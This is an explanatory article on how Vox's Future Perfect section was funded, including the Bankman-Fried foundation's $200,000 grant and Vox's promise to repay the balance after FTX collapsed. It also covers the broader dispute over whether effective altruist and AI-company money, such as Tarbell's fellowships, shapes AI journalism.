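# Vox's Future Perfect, the Bankman-Fried Grant and the Dispute over Effective Altruist Money in AI Journalism

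## What Future Perfect is and who paid for it before 2022

Future Perfect is a section of the American news site Vox. It opened in October 2018 to cover the world through ideas from effective altruism, and charitable grants have paid for much of its work. In August 2022 it received $200,000 from the family foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. That grant drew the section into a wider dispute over whether donors who fear a catastrophe from AI influence how the press covers AI. By the time of the grant, the section had relied on grants for almost four years, and one of its writers had publicly explained how the funding worked.

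### Effective altruism and the worry about AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Its members hold that a stranger's wellbeing counts as much as a neighbour's, and many extend this to animals and to people not yet born. They compare causes, usually by asking how big a problem is, how much difference extra money would make and how much other people already spend on it. Some members give to malaria charities recommended by GiveWell, a group that rates charities on the evidence for their work. Others campaign against factory farming. Many rank the risk from AI among the most pressing problems.

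AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The case for making it a top priority rests on a moral premise and a technical one. The moral premise is that future generations matter. If they do, extinction would not only kill everyone alive but also prevent the lives of everyone who might have followed, so even a small reduction in its probability could be very valuable.

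The technical premise is that advanced AI is hard to make safe, whoever builds it. Kelsey Piper contrasted this view with a simpler one in *Future Perfect*, an October 2019 talk about her first year writing for the section. In the simpler view, technology companies will probably do something stupid with AI, and governments should regulate them before they do. In the more complicated view, a company, a government or a nonprofit would all face the same very hard technical problems, and the results could be bad even under rules that had looked cautious. Someone who rejects either premise has much less reason to prioritize AI over malaria.

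Bankman-Fried, a former trader at the New York firm Jane Street, founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and became one of the movement's largest donors. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud and conspiracy.

### The launch

The idea for the section began with an argument between Dylan Matthews and Ezra Klein, two journalists who had covered Senate procedure together at the Washington Post. According to Piper, Matthews would ask whether any of it was really important, and Klein would answer that if they covered what was really important, they would only ever write about malaria. Klein later co-founded Vox, and Matthews joined him there. When they heard that the Rockefeller Foundation might pay for journalism that stepped back from the news cycle, they sought the funding.

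Future Perfect opened on 15 October 2018. Matthews led it with Elbert Ventura, Vox's senior policy editor, and the other writers were Piper and Abby Higgins. According to Nieman Lab's *Will Vox’s new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018), the Rockefeller Foundation gave $380,000 over 14 months to launch it. The first day's articles included an interview with Bill Gates, an analysis of ways out of extreme poverty and a piece on epidemics by Ron Klain, who had run the Obama administration's Ebola response.

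Vox and the foundation gave Nieman Lab different reasons for the project. Matthews said that some subjects with large effects on human beings got too little space in ordinary news sections, and that the press treated animal welfare as a matter for animal rights people. Matt Herrick, the foundation's spokesperson, said that lifting many people out of poverty would take big ideas, and that newly wealthy people and organisations were starting to bet on such ideas, so journalism about the results was in the public interest. Herrick did not cite AI as a reason. The foundation does not seem to have steered the work much. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity within the EA movement, said in its introduction to a 2019 podcast interview with Piper that Rockefeller had given the section very little editorial direction.

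A year after Future Perfect launched, three writers were producing three or four articles a week, along with a newsletter and a podcast. Their coverage of global health and development included microfinance, cash transfers and programmes for the very poorest. Their coverage of animals included conditions in factory farms and the rise of plant-based meat. On existential risk, they wrote long explanations of why someone might worry about AI or biosecurity (protection against dangerous pathogens, natural or engineered), and shorter news pieces on advances in AI. Well before anyone cited Future Perfect as an example of donor influence, the podcast's second season covered philanthropy, including how donors had shaped the values of the movements they funded.

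### How the grant worked

Piper explained how the funding worked when she took questions after her talk. Vox used the Rockefeller money to hire a few writers, an editor and a social media manager, and to move Matthews off the politics beat so that he could work on Future Perfect full time. The company still sold advertising against the section's articles, but that income went to Vox's main business, and the section did not need a certain number of page views to survive. Many departments at Vox had traffic targets. Piper said she and her colleagues felt much less of that pressure, although page views were "still pretty important" because writers want people to read their work.

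Her traffic figures show that coverage of global health and development needed the protection. Articles on those subjects rarely reached many more than the 10,000 or so people who read almost everything the section published, while an article on the backlash against plant-based meat reached 2.5 million people in a few days. Pieces about bad science and failed replications did better than she had expected, and AI did "pretty well".

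Her interviewer, Nathan Labenz, then asked whether the section could have supported itself on its traffic. Piper said that Vox had planned to keep the writers even without grants, but that they would probably have run fewer of the stories that performed poorly and put more effort into AI and plant-based meat.

According to Piper, the Rockefeller grant paid for articles about poverty that advertising would not have supported, and without it AI would have made up a larger share of the coverage. Her account counts against the simplest complaint about donor money, which is that readers get articles about AI risk because a donor pays for them.

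This was only one writer's guess about something that never happened, and she was talking about money given to the whole section by a funder with no particular interest in AI. A grant for a named project, or from a donor with strong views on AI, could work quite differently. In a newsletter looking back on what the section had published, Matthews listed its coverage of AI and existential risks among the things he was proud of, and thought it unlikely that Vox would have published such pieces without Future Perfect. Both accounts can be right. The Rockefeller grant helped create a team that cared about AI risk, which probably meant more AI coverage at Vox overall, and it also let that team spend less of its time on AI than the traffic would have justified.

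Grants also made the section dependent on its funders. Rockefeller did not renew its grant, so after one year the section had to find other funding for most of its work. Piper said that the foundation had not been especially unhappy, but that paying for a news section was a stretch from its usual work.

### The section's account of its ties to the movement

Piper told the audience that she, Matthews and Klein were all effective altruists and were doing Future Perfect because they thought it could do a lot of good. She also said that it was "not an EA project". Vox's priority, she said, was good journalism, and the good that an article might do was one consideration among many. She said the section would send readers to GiveWell as long as that was the best place to send them, but would report in detail if GiveWell turned out to be fraudulently buying yachts.

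The name was also meant to keep Vox and the effective altruism movement separate. Neither wanted to call the section anything like "Effective Altruism Vox". Piper said the movement did not want Vox's mistakes attributed to it, and Vox wanted to protect its editorial independence, the rule that funders have no say in what it covers or how. She admitted that many readers connected the two anyway.

Future Perfect was closer to the effective altruism movement than its name suggests. Piper found many of her story ideas on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. As her first evidence that the section was doing good, she cited about $250,000 that donors who named Vox as their reason had given to GiveWell's recommended charities in 2018, though Future Perfect existed for less than three months of that year. Some effective altruists feared that publicity about AI would spread the simple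 story about reckless companies and make the harder technical problem more difficult to explain later. Piper said that she wanted to stay in tune with the community's opinion on this, and invited people to email her when an article struck them as harmful. No donor asked for any of this. The writers shared the movement's concerns before the grants came, and that alone could explain any lean towards the movement in their coverage.

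Piper said Future Perfect was open to donors who cared about effective altruism and to donors who did not, and she saw advantages and drawbacks in each. But it would probably not take money directly from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's conferences, or from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), a leading funder of AI safety work backed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. She thought such money would interfere with readers, "and possibly us", feeling that the writers were free to say what they thought.

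She worried that a grant makes readers doubtful and might make writers cautious, even if the funder gives no orders. Taken strictly, that reasoning applies to more than two organisations, because a rich individual with the same convictions could have the same effect on readers and writers. One can fairly reply that a section on effective altruism has to report on Open Philanthropy and the Centre all the time. Their money would therefore create a conflict of interest nearly every week, while a private donor might never come up in an article, though that difference lasts only as long as the donor stays out of the news.

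Other newsrooms had different limits on whose money they would accept. Open Philanthropy's *theguardian.org — Journalism on Factory Farming and Animal Cruelty (2020)* records a $900,000 grant, awarded three months after Piper's talk, to the nonprofit that raises money for the Guardian's journalism. The association may have been less risky for the Guardian, since few readers would have thought it spoke for effective altruism.

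### The donors after Rockefeller

In October 2019 Piper said that new funders would keep the section going in much the same way for another year, and that an announcement would follow soon. The fullest public list of the funders is in the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Future Perfect*, which takes its names from Vox's *Support Future Perfect* (29 October 2021). The list includes years but no amounts, though tax filings and press reports supply some of them.

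| Donor | Years listed | Known amount |
|---|---|---|
| Rockefeller Foundation | 2018–2019 | $380,000 |
| James McClave | 2020 | None published |
| Animal Charity Evaluators | 2020–2021 | None published |
| BEMC Foundation | 2021–2023 | $611,527 in 2021; probably $1,834,581 in 2022 |

Animal Charity Evaluators does for animal charities roughly what GiveWell does for charities that help people. Vox credited it in the episode notes with making possible a season of the *Future Perfect* podcast about meat, so at least part of its support went to that subject. An organisation that promotes ways to help animals was therefore paying for journalism about how people treat them, but the notes allowed listeners to take that into account.

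McClave and the BEMC Foundation are nearly the same donor. Casey Tolan (2024) identified McClave and his wife, Emily Berger, as the foundation's officers in *One of the top donors to a pro-Biden dark-money group*, a report for CNN. The couple both worked at Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's old firm. Tolan put the foundation's total gifts to Future Perfect at about $2.5 million.

The yearly figures come from the foundation's tax filings, as compiled in two online databases. Grantable's *Bemc Foundation* page lists one grant in 2021 and one in 2022, without naming the recipients. GrantExec's *Bemc Foundation* page shows that the smaller grant, from 2021, went to the "Vox Media Future Perfect Project" to fund its operations. We can safely infer that the 2022 grant went there too, since the two add up to $2,446,108, which fits Tolan's total, and the second is exactly three times the first.

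The section grew considerably around this time. In July 2021, Piper called it "grant-funded" in *Vox's Future Perfect is hiring* (2021), an EA Forum post that advertised three one-year fellowships and told applicants they did not need a background in journalism. According to the edit history of the EA Forum entry, the team had four people in November 2021 and eight a month later. By August 2022 it had nine. The BEMC money is the most likely explanation for the growth, though no public document connects the two.

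McClave also invested in Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. In May 2021, the company named him among the investors in its first large funding round, of $124 million (Anthropic, 2021). Moskovitz was another. McClave invested again in the next round, in 2022, and Tolan noted that Bankman-Fried was also an investor in the company. Future Perfect, which wrote regularly about AI, thus had a part-owner of an AI developer as its largest known donor. It is unclear whether he stood to gain or lose from alarming articles about AI, which could hurt an AI company or help one that presented itself as the careful alternative. McClave began supporting Future Perfect in 2020, before he invested in Anthropic, and neither Tolan's report nor the filings contain any sign that he sought a say in the coverage. He and Berger declined to comment to Tolan.

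The record for these years is incomplete. No figures are published for McClave's personal gift in 2020 or the sums from Animal Charity Evaluators. The list covers only "major donors" and rests on a page from October 2021, so it omits anyone who first gave in the ten months after that. It also omits Bankman-Fried's foundation. The month of BEMC's 2022 grant is unknown, so that money may have arrived before or after the $200,000 from Bankman-Fried's foundation. It was about nine times as large.

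## The $200,000 grant: award, disclosure, pause and promised return

In August 2022, Building a Stronger Future awarded Future Perfect $200,000 for a reporting project that Vox planned for 2023. Bankman-Fried ran the family foundation with his brother Gabe, and it also funded several other news organisations. He gave money through other organisations too, the best known of which was the FTX Future Fund.

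### What the money was for

The project was about "technological and innovation bottlenecks that hamper human progress", not AI risk. Emmons quoted this description from Vox in *REVEALED*, an article for the conservative site the Post Millennial. Vox does not seem to have published an outline, so the project may have included some coverage of AI. But a project about what holds technology back would probably have treated faster progress as good, while people who fear an AI catastrophe often want AI to develop more slowly. The grant is therefore poor evidence that a donor paid Vox to raise alarm about AI.

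The donor still hoped to affect what people read. Matthews later wrote that the Bankman-Fried foundations wanted to fund journalism and political work that would improve humanity's long-term prospects. That aim covers AI, along with pandemics, nuclear war and much else.

Matthews also said that Future Perfect owned whatever it produced and kept its editorial independence, as it did under all its grants. Such terms stop a donor from ordering or vetoing an article, but they have less effect on the choice of subject, because a donor who funds a named project knows its subject before signing. Neither Vox nor the foundation seems to have said which of them proposed this project.

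The terms did not rule out informal contact either. Matthews never met Bankman-Fried or spoke to him one to one, but a couple of times people from Bankman-Fried's charity or political networks emailed Matthews to pitch ideas and copied Bankman-Fried. Matthews saw this as a sign of how little separation there was between Bankman-Fried and his giving, and most foundations do not work that way. Matthews did not say what the ideas were or whether any led to an article.

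### Disclosure and pause

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Vox paused the project and disclosed the grant in its coverage of the collapse, which soon included Piper's interview with Bankman-Fried. In Vox's general guide to the affair, *FTX’s implosion and SBF’s arrest, explained*, Stewart listed some of the famous people Bankman-Fried had associated with, then added in brackets that his foundation had awarded Future Perfect a grant for a 2023 project that was "now on pause". She named the foundation but did not give the amount.

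It is unclear whether readers could have learned of the grant before the collapse. By the time Emmons wrote, Vox's funding page listed it with a note that the project was paused, but Vox may have listed the grant before adding the note. ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, had been more open about its grant from the same foundation. Its February 2022 press release gave the amount and purpose and quoted Gabe Bankman-Fried.

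### Why Vox did not give the money back at once

Bahamian authorities arrested Bankman-Fried on 12 December. On the same day, Matthews published *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022), an essay mostly about what had gone wrong in the movement. It began with a disclosure of the grant and its amount. Matthews wrote that Future Perfect was discussing what to do with the money, and that the core question was "What's the best way to do good with it?" He thought giving it back was not simple because nobody could be sure where it would end up or whether it would help repay the victims.

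He had a point about the practical difficulty. About 130 companies were in the bankruptcy, perhaps a million creditors had lost money, and FTX's new chief executive had found the accounts in chaos. Sending a cheque to the foundation would have meant returning the money to the Bankman-Frieds. Other recipients had the same problem. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation. Its *Funding from FTX* (2022) warned that ARC might not know for some time how to return the money responsibly.

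But ARC had already decided that the $1.25 million morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, whatever the law said, and it promised not to spend the money in the meantime. Asking how to do the most good with the money assumes instead that the recipient gets to choose where it goes. An effective altruist might have answered that question by donating to a malaria charity, which would have done nothing for the people who lost their deposits. Matthews did mention repaying the victims, so his position may have been closer to ARC's than his wording suggests. As ARC pointed out, its decision was also easier because it had spent little of the grant and other supporters were happy to fill the gap.

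Knowing what he knew in December, Matthews wished Vox had not accepted the grant, because the money had not helped the section's reporting at all and had put its reputation at risk. Judging by what Vox knew in August, however, he did not regret accepting it. American newsrooms had cut 26 percent of their jobs between 2008 and 2020, digital advertising had not replaced lost print revenue, and Vox needed income like everyone else. He also wrote that there was little reason at the time to think Bankman-Fried had obtained his money dishonestly. Matthews had long thought crypto was close to a scam, but he distinguished between selling a foolish product and stealing money.

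### The statement of 19 December

Matthews had not said how much of the grant Vox had already spent. Later that week, Defector published *Sam Bankman-Fried Is Where Media Patronage Was Always Headed*. Its reporter had emailed Matthews and three members of Vox's communications team to ask how much was spent, what it had paid for, who was deciding what to do with the rest, and when they would decide. Nobody replied before publication.

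On Monday 19 December a Vox spokesperson told Defector that Vox had spent $14,000 of the $200,000 grant before the news of FTX's bankruptcy and the suspected fraud. The spokesperson said that the project and any further spending remained on hold, and that Future Perfect intended to turn over the balance ($186,000) to a restitution fund "if and when a restitution fund is created". The spokesperson did not say what the $14,000 had bought. The project was not due to start until 2023, so the money most likely went to planning and early research.

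Several outlets got the details wrong:

- Mediaite's *Vox Media to Return Most of Grant* quoted the spokesperson as saying that $14,000 of the money "was suspended", and credited the news to Oliver Darcy of CNN. InfluenceWatch, an online database of political and media organisations, copied the same word and cited Darcy's newsletter. Vox's statement to Defector has "expended", which is surely right. If Vox had merely frozen the $14,000, it would have had no reason to offer only a "balance".
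- Mediaite also described innovation bottlenecks as the subject of Future Perfect as a whole. They were the subject of this one project.
- The Fine Print (2022), a newsletter about the New York media, summarized a Washington Post report on 29 December and had Vox giving back the full $200,000. Vox had promised only what was left.

It is less clear whether the foundation had paid the whole $200,000. Matthews and Stewart both wrote that it had "awarded" the grant, which could describe a promise, while Defector reported that Vox "received" $200,000. Matthews wished that Vox had not taken the money, and the spokesperson talked of turning over a balance, so Vox clearly held a substantial sum. Nobody has published a payment date or a receipt. The foundation paid its larger, multi-year grants in instalments, but a single payment would have been normal for a small grant to a one-year project. Vox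 had probably received the full amount by November. If it had not, it owed less than $186,000.

### The other newsrooms

In the week after the bankruptcy, Fortune (2022) reported that organisations funded by Bankman-Fried were scrambling for answers and new money. Vox's grant was one of the smaller sums at stake.

| Recipient | Promised | Received | Subject | What happened to the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
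| ProPublica | $5 million over three years | $1.6 million | Pandemics and biosecurity | Agreed in November 2023 to return it to the FTX estate |
| The Intercept | $4 million | $500,000 | Pandemic prevention and biosafety | Undecided at the end of 2022; no later outcome on record |
| Law and Justice Journalism Project | Funding for its first year | About $630,000 | Reporting on criminal justice | Mostly spent on supporting journalists |
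| Semafor | An investment, not a grant | Undisclosed at the time | General news | Reportedly planned to buy out the investment |

None of the foundation's known media grants was for covering AI, so they aren't evidence that it set out to buy such coverage. The two multimillion-dollar grants were for reporting on pandemics, the cause Gabe Bankman-Fried also lobbied for in Washington.

ProPublica's case is the closest to Vox's and the best documented. Defector reported that ProPublica had received $5 million and expected $10 million more, but ProPublica (2022) gives $5 million as the total. The day after Vox's statement, ProPublica announced that it would return the first payment of $1.6 million and had ended its relationship with the foundation. According to a staff memo reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2022), it would hold the money in a separate account until a bankruptcy judge or another legal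 authority decided where it should go. It had also told FTX's bankruptcy lawyers this. It would continue its pandemic reporting with other funding.

ProPublica promised to return everything it had received, and so did ARC, although ARC had spent some of its grant. Vox subtracted the $14,000 it had already spent. The sum is trivial, and Vox had spent it in good faith, but an FTX customer might fairly ask why depositors should bear the loss. ProPublica's commitment was also firmer because it named an account and contacted the estate, while Vox was waiting for a fund that did not yet exist. This comparison somewhat favors ProPublica, since a large nonprofit with many donors can replace $1.6 million more easily than most newsrooms could.

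The Intercept, another nonprofit investigative site, received its $500,000 in September 2022. It expected $250,000 more that December and the remaining $3.25 million over the following two years. On 11 November, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, it published an article about congressional races in Oregon that described Bankman-Fried's heavy spending on Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist running for the House. The article did not mention the grant. When Defector asked about this, a spokesperson admitted that the omission was a mistake and said that The Intercept had since added an editor's note to every article mentioning Bankman-Fried, including those from before the grant. The spokesperson also maintained that its coverage of his politics had been critical throughout. The Oregon article was unflattering, and it shows no sign of a favour to the donor.

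Bankman-Fried had invested in Semafor, a news start-up, as part of a $25 million funding round, so it could not simply return the money as it would a grant. He used a "simple agreement for future equity", under which an investor pays now and may receive shares later. Semafor told its staff that he therefore held no shares, and that it could buy back his interest if he turned out to have committed crimes. In December it was waiting for guidance from the government agencies investigating him. Blockworks' *News Startup Semafor To Return Funds Linked to FTX Founder* later relayed a report that Semafor intended to redeem the investment.

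The Block, which covers the crypto industry, had the worst disclosure of these outlets. According to Axios, it did not reveal Bankman-Fried's investment until the news came out in December 2022, and at that point it had no plans to return the money.

### Whether Vox handed over the balance

No public record shows whether Vox paid the $186,000, which it had promised to give to a restitution fund if one was created. A fund with exactly that name may never have existed, but the condition was in substance met by November 2023. By then ProPublica, which had received money from the same foundation as Vox, had reached an agreement with the group of bankrupt companies led by FTX and Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. The group's job was to return funds to customers. Fortune (2025) reported that the estate paid $1.2 billion in February 2025 to customers with claims below $50,000, the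 first step in a plan that could distribute $16.5 billion. Matthews had doubted in 2022 that returned money would reach the victims, but by 2025 there was an established way for it to do so.

The estate was also willing to sue to recover charitable grants. In 2024 it sued Manifold Markets, a forecasting company that had applied to the FTX Future Fund for $500,000 to set up a charitable arm, now called Manifund. According to *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M* (Piancey, 2026), the estate added the charity to the case in July 2025 and raised its demand to at least $1,508,000, and the two sides had not settled by September 2026. Vox's balance was about an eighth of that amount and may not have been worth a lawsuit.

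Vox may still have returned the money. The estate does not seem to have had to file its smaller settlements publicly, so Vox could have repaid $186,000 without a trace in the court record. ProPublica had announced its grant in a press release and had good reason to announce the return the same way. Vox had less reason to publicize a repayment, but it could have told readers in one line on its funding page that it had kept its promise.

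## How donors are said to shape AI coverage, and the replies

The collapse of FTX started an argument about donors and the press that soon went well beyond Vox. Critics made four complaints, often without distinguishing them, though a reply to one does not necessarily answer the others. They said that money buys favorable coverage of the donor, that newsrooms come to depend on rich people, that donors choose which subjects and reporters get funded, and that the press quotes warnings about AI without mentioning who funds the people giving them.

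### Kind coverage of the donor

Ten days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, the libertarian magazine Reason published *Did Sam Bankman-Fried's Millions Buy the Media's Loyalty?*, in which Soave (2022) asked whether Bankman-Fried had thought he was "buying goodwill and favorable coverage". The supposed mechanism is that an outlet that has taken money, or hopes for more, criticizes the donor less. As evidence for the motive, Soave cited messages between Bankman-Fried and a Vox reporter. When the reporter asked whether his talk of ethics was mostly a front, Bankman-Fried answered that it was not all of it, "but it's a lot".

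Soave's examples of soft coverage came from newspapers that, as he pointed out, Bankman-Fried had not funded. The New York Times wrote about a company that had expanded too fast and missed warning signs, when Soave thought it should have written about fraud. The Washington Post focused on the pandemic work that the collapse had interrupted. Soave hoped that admiration for Bankman-Fried's philanthropy did not explain the coverage. The closest he came to citing a funded outlet was a post by the Vox co-founder Matthew Yglesias, but Yglesias had published it on his own Substack and had earlier turned down a business opportunity with Bankman-Fried.

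If unfunded newspapers were just as gentle, money is not needed to explain it. Legal caution probably explains some of the gentleness, since prosecutors did not charge Bankman-Fried until December and newspapers are usually slow to call someone a fraudster before charges are filed. Soave had raised a question more than an accusation, and he granted that most of the outlets he named had done praiseworthy work. The complaint is also about articles on Bankman-Fried, so even if it were true, it would be little evidence about AI coverage.

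### Dependence on rich patrons

Defector rejected the idea that Bankman-Fried had bought anyone's loyalty, and blamed "disingenuous commenters" for spreading it. Defector's staff own the site and subscribers provide most of its income, so it has its own reasons to dislike patronage. It argued that the grants did harm even if every article was fair, because they helped entrench a system in which newsrooms survive by "begging for crumbs from ultra-wealthy benefactors". Such a newsroom takes money without asking much about it, and can end up holding stolen funds.

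Defector did not think refusing such money would fix anything. It wanted public funding for the media, democratically controlled newsrooms and much more openness about who pays. It thought billionaire-owned outlets did no better, citing the layoffs at Jeff Bezos's Washington Post. It also urged people to watch how donors' money affects agenda-setting, meaning which subjects get covered as distinct from what the articles say.

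Sharene Azmi of the Institute for Nonprofit News, which vets its members for editorial independence, told the Columbia Journalism Review that concern about donors affecting coverage was overblown, and that people had raised the same concern about advertisers. Votebeat, a newsroom that covers elections, doesn't let its reporters talk to funders, suggest new ones or attend fundraising events. Such rules protect the articles, but they don't address Defector's concern, that a newsroom's budget can collapse along with its donor.

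Choosing donors more carefully has drawbacks too. Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of ProPublica, has long resisted vetting donors for their politics. He thinks a newsroom with a list of banned donors invites doubts about whether it can cover them fairly, and seems to endorse everyone else. But in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (2026), he also warned about OpenAI, which has become the largest corporate supporter of American journalism. It has given newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years, partly through two organisations that have been Tofel's consulting clients. If dependence on donors is a danger to AI coverage, the danger comes from OpenAI, one of the companies reporters most need to investigate, as well as from donors who fear AI.

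### Donors who choose the subject

The most serious complaint is that donors influence coverage before it is written, by choosing what to fund. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who says Google fired her over a paper on the dangers of large language models, made this argument about AI research in Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022). "Research priorities follow the funding," she wrote. She listed Bankman-Fried, Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn among the billionaires paying for work to prevent an AI apocalypse. Her examples included Anthropic, which had raised $704 million, mostly from such donors by her account, and a conference workshop on AI safety that offered $100,000 in prizes with sponsorship from the FTX Future Fund.

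Gebru was writing about laboratories and universities, not newsrooms. She thought the money sped up the building of harmful products in the name of safety, whereas technology investors now complain that it slows AI down. One reader on the EA Forum replied that Gebru was wrong to think the financial interests of AI investors had captured the movement, but that effective altruists could best prove it by working on the harms she had described.

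Her general point applies fairly easily to journalism, where a donor can influence coverage without giving orders. A donor who pays for reporters on one subject will get more articles about it, even if the reporters write whatever they like. The coverage may also match the funder's views because the funder picked people who already held them.

### The Tarbell Center

Critics now make this case mainly against the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit founded in 2022 that pays reporters to cover AI in established newsrooms. Its fellowship lasts a year. Fellows take a ten-week course on AI and journalism, attend a week-long summit near San Francisco and spend nine months at a major news outlet, according to *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants* (Roush, 2026). Tarbell pays early-career fellows $60,000 to $80,000, and more experienced ones up to $110,000. Hosts have included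 Bloomberg, Time, the Guardian, NBC News and the Verge. Tarbell had seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025.

Tarbell also pays for individual stories. Tarbell Grants' *Fund in-depth reporting on AI and its impacts* offered $1,000 to $15,000 for reporting on the harms of advanced models and the inner workings and lobbying of AI companies. A panel of journalists judges the applications. The members listed by Creative Writing News included an editor at the Wall Street Journal and Casey Newton, then a host of the podcast *Hard Fork*.

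In October 2026 Tarbell pledged a much larger sum, promising newsrooms and other reporting projects $10 million by the end of 2027 (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). The first grant was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast by Newton and Kevin Roose (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). Newton had judged applications for one Tarbell programme before his own show received money from another, which shows how small the field is. No report suggests that he had any part in the decision to fund his show.

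Almost all the money comes from people close to effective altruism. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a public database of AI safety grants, records about $26 million since 2022.

| Funder | Recorded total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23,100,930 | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $2,110,000 | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | Under 1% |

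The conservative Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* made the critics' case in late 2025. Its reporters reviewed articles by that year's fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. They also noted that NBC News had taken on a Tarbell fellow a month before announcing major layoffs. This is probably the article's best detail, because it shows how outside money can protect one beat while a newsroom cuts others.

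The review is weak evidence. The Examiner gave no counts and did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters, who also write a great deal about safety and regulation. Many of the subjects it listed, such as deepfakes, cheating, bigoted chatbots and data centres' energy use, are closer to Gebru's concerns than to fears of extinction. It also cited The Argument, a political magazine that received $1 million from Open Philanthropy for journalism on "abundance, progress, and economic growth" and later ran some articles critical of AI companies. Like the Vox grant, that money was for work on progress rather than on the dangers of AI.

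The partisan newsletter Dossier made a sharper version of this argument in *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, whose title refers to the average grant per article. Tarbell's staff make the final decision when the judges disagree, and Dossier called choosing between pitches "editorial power of the most consequential sort". This is a good argument even without the newsletter's talk of an "influence operation". Dossier went too far in saying that readers have no way of knowing about the funding, since it opened by quoting the line that discloses Tarbell's support. But that line does not mention Moskovitz, and few readers will look up who funds Tarbell.

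Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, says there is a strict firewall between its funding and its fellows' work, and that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". Tarbell is supposed to judge applicants on their journalism and their understanding of AI, whatever their ideology. Tani (2025) reports in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that the fellows answer to the newsroom's editors, according to people familiar with the placements at several outlets. Coefficient Giving also says it is not involved in coverage decisions.

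There is no good reason to doubt these replies, but they address only the claim that donors control the articles. Tarbell and its largest funder have been open about wanting to affect what gets covered. Tarbell warned on its Manifund fundraising page that without intervention newsrooms would probably fail to cover AI "with the urgency required". It told potential applicants in *Tarbell Fellowship 2024*, an EA Forum post, that journalists could "drive engagement with specific policy proposals & safety standards". According to Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good*, Open Philanthropy categorized a $999,000 grant for the fellowship under "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction".

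Tarbell also publishes *Transformer*, whose *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) commits it to covering AI on the view that radically powerful systems may be coming and could pose risks to society as a whole. The policy gives funders no role in choosing stories and requires disclosure when an article is about one of them. Readers of *Transformer* can see its outlook, but a Tarbell fellow's article in a general newspaper carries no such statement. It may not need one, because the fellow may not share that outlook.

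The effect of the money is harder to judge. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whom Tarbell's fellows have interviewed, said they were better prepared and more accurate than the average journalist and asked critical questions. He also recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell, so he was not a neutral judge. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and broadly shares the donors' fears, doubted that the area needed much more investment because technology reporting was already increasing every day. If he is right, much of this coverage would exist without Tarbell, and Tarbell's donors and critics both overestimate its effect.

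### The NBC News article

A disclosure problem made the dispute public. On 15 October 2025, NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas, which they saw as intimidation. The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and one of the groups in the article was a Tarbell funder, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI.

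OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter. By Tani's account, the company was not frustrated with the reporting itself. NBC then quietly added a disclosure to the article. Crosson said it was "telling" that OpenAI had tried to discredit the journalism instead of answering its findings. An executive at an outlet that had worked with Tarbell thought the company was looking for a conspiracy.

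OpenAI was right about the disclosure, and NBC in effect conceded it. The institute provided less than one percent of Tarbell's recorded funding, and nobody has shown that it influenced the article, but it was a party to the dispute and NBC should have told readers about the link from the start. The omission doesn't make the story wrong, because the subpoenas were real and a newsroom with no connection to Tarbell could have reported them in the same way.

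Tani thought the fellows had produced legitimate scoops, including some critical of Anthropic. But Tani also thought editors should think twice about taking in journalists paid by a group with a point of view when trust in the media is so low. Tani's outlet, Semafor, had briefly hosted a fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work. A leading thinker on media ethics declined to give Tani an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

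Like Tarbell, OpenAI has since relied on a promise of editorial independence. When it bought the talk show hosted by Jordi Hays and John Coogan, its executive Chris Lehane told Semafor that the agreement included one. Anyone who finds that promise unconvincing from an owner has reason to be at least a little sceptical of it from a donor, though an owner has far more power over a show than Tarbell has over the Guardian.

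### Warnings without their context

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, focuses mainly on the people reporters quote. She argues that donors fund research institutes and campaign groups, which issue warnings that journalists repeat without explaining where they came from. This could happen even at a newsroom that has never taken a grant.

Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* calculated that effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into work on AI existential risk since 2014, mainly through Open Philanthropy. It said that the resulting movement "took over the AI industry, AI media coverage, and AI regulation". Its main evidence of influence on media coverage was the attention the press gave to two open letters in 2023. One, organised by the Future of Life Institute, asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful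 models. The other, from the Center for AI Safety, compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The center got over 90 percent of its money from Open Philanthropy.

In her later essay, Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she makes the more modest request that reporters ask who is giving a warning, what ideas lie behind it and who pays for the work. She says they need not denounce every claim. This is good advice, and it should also apply to people who promote AI. An article quoting an executive on the benefits of AI should mention the executive's shares in the company.

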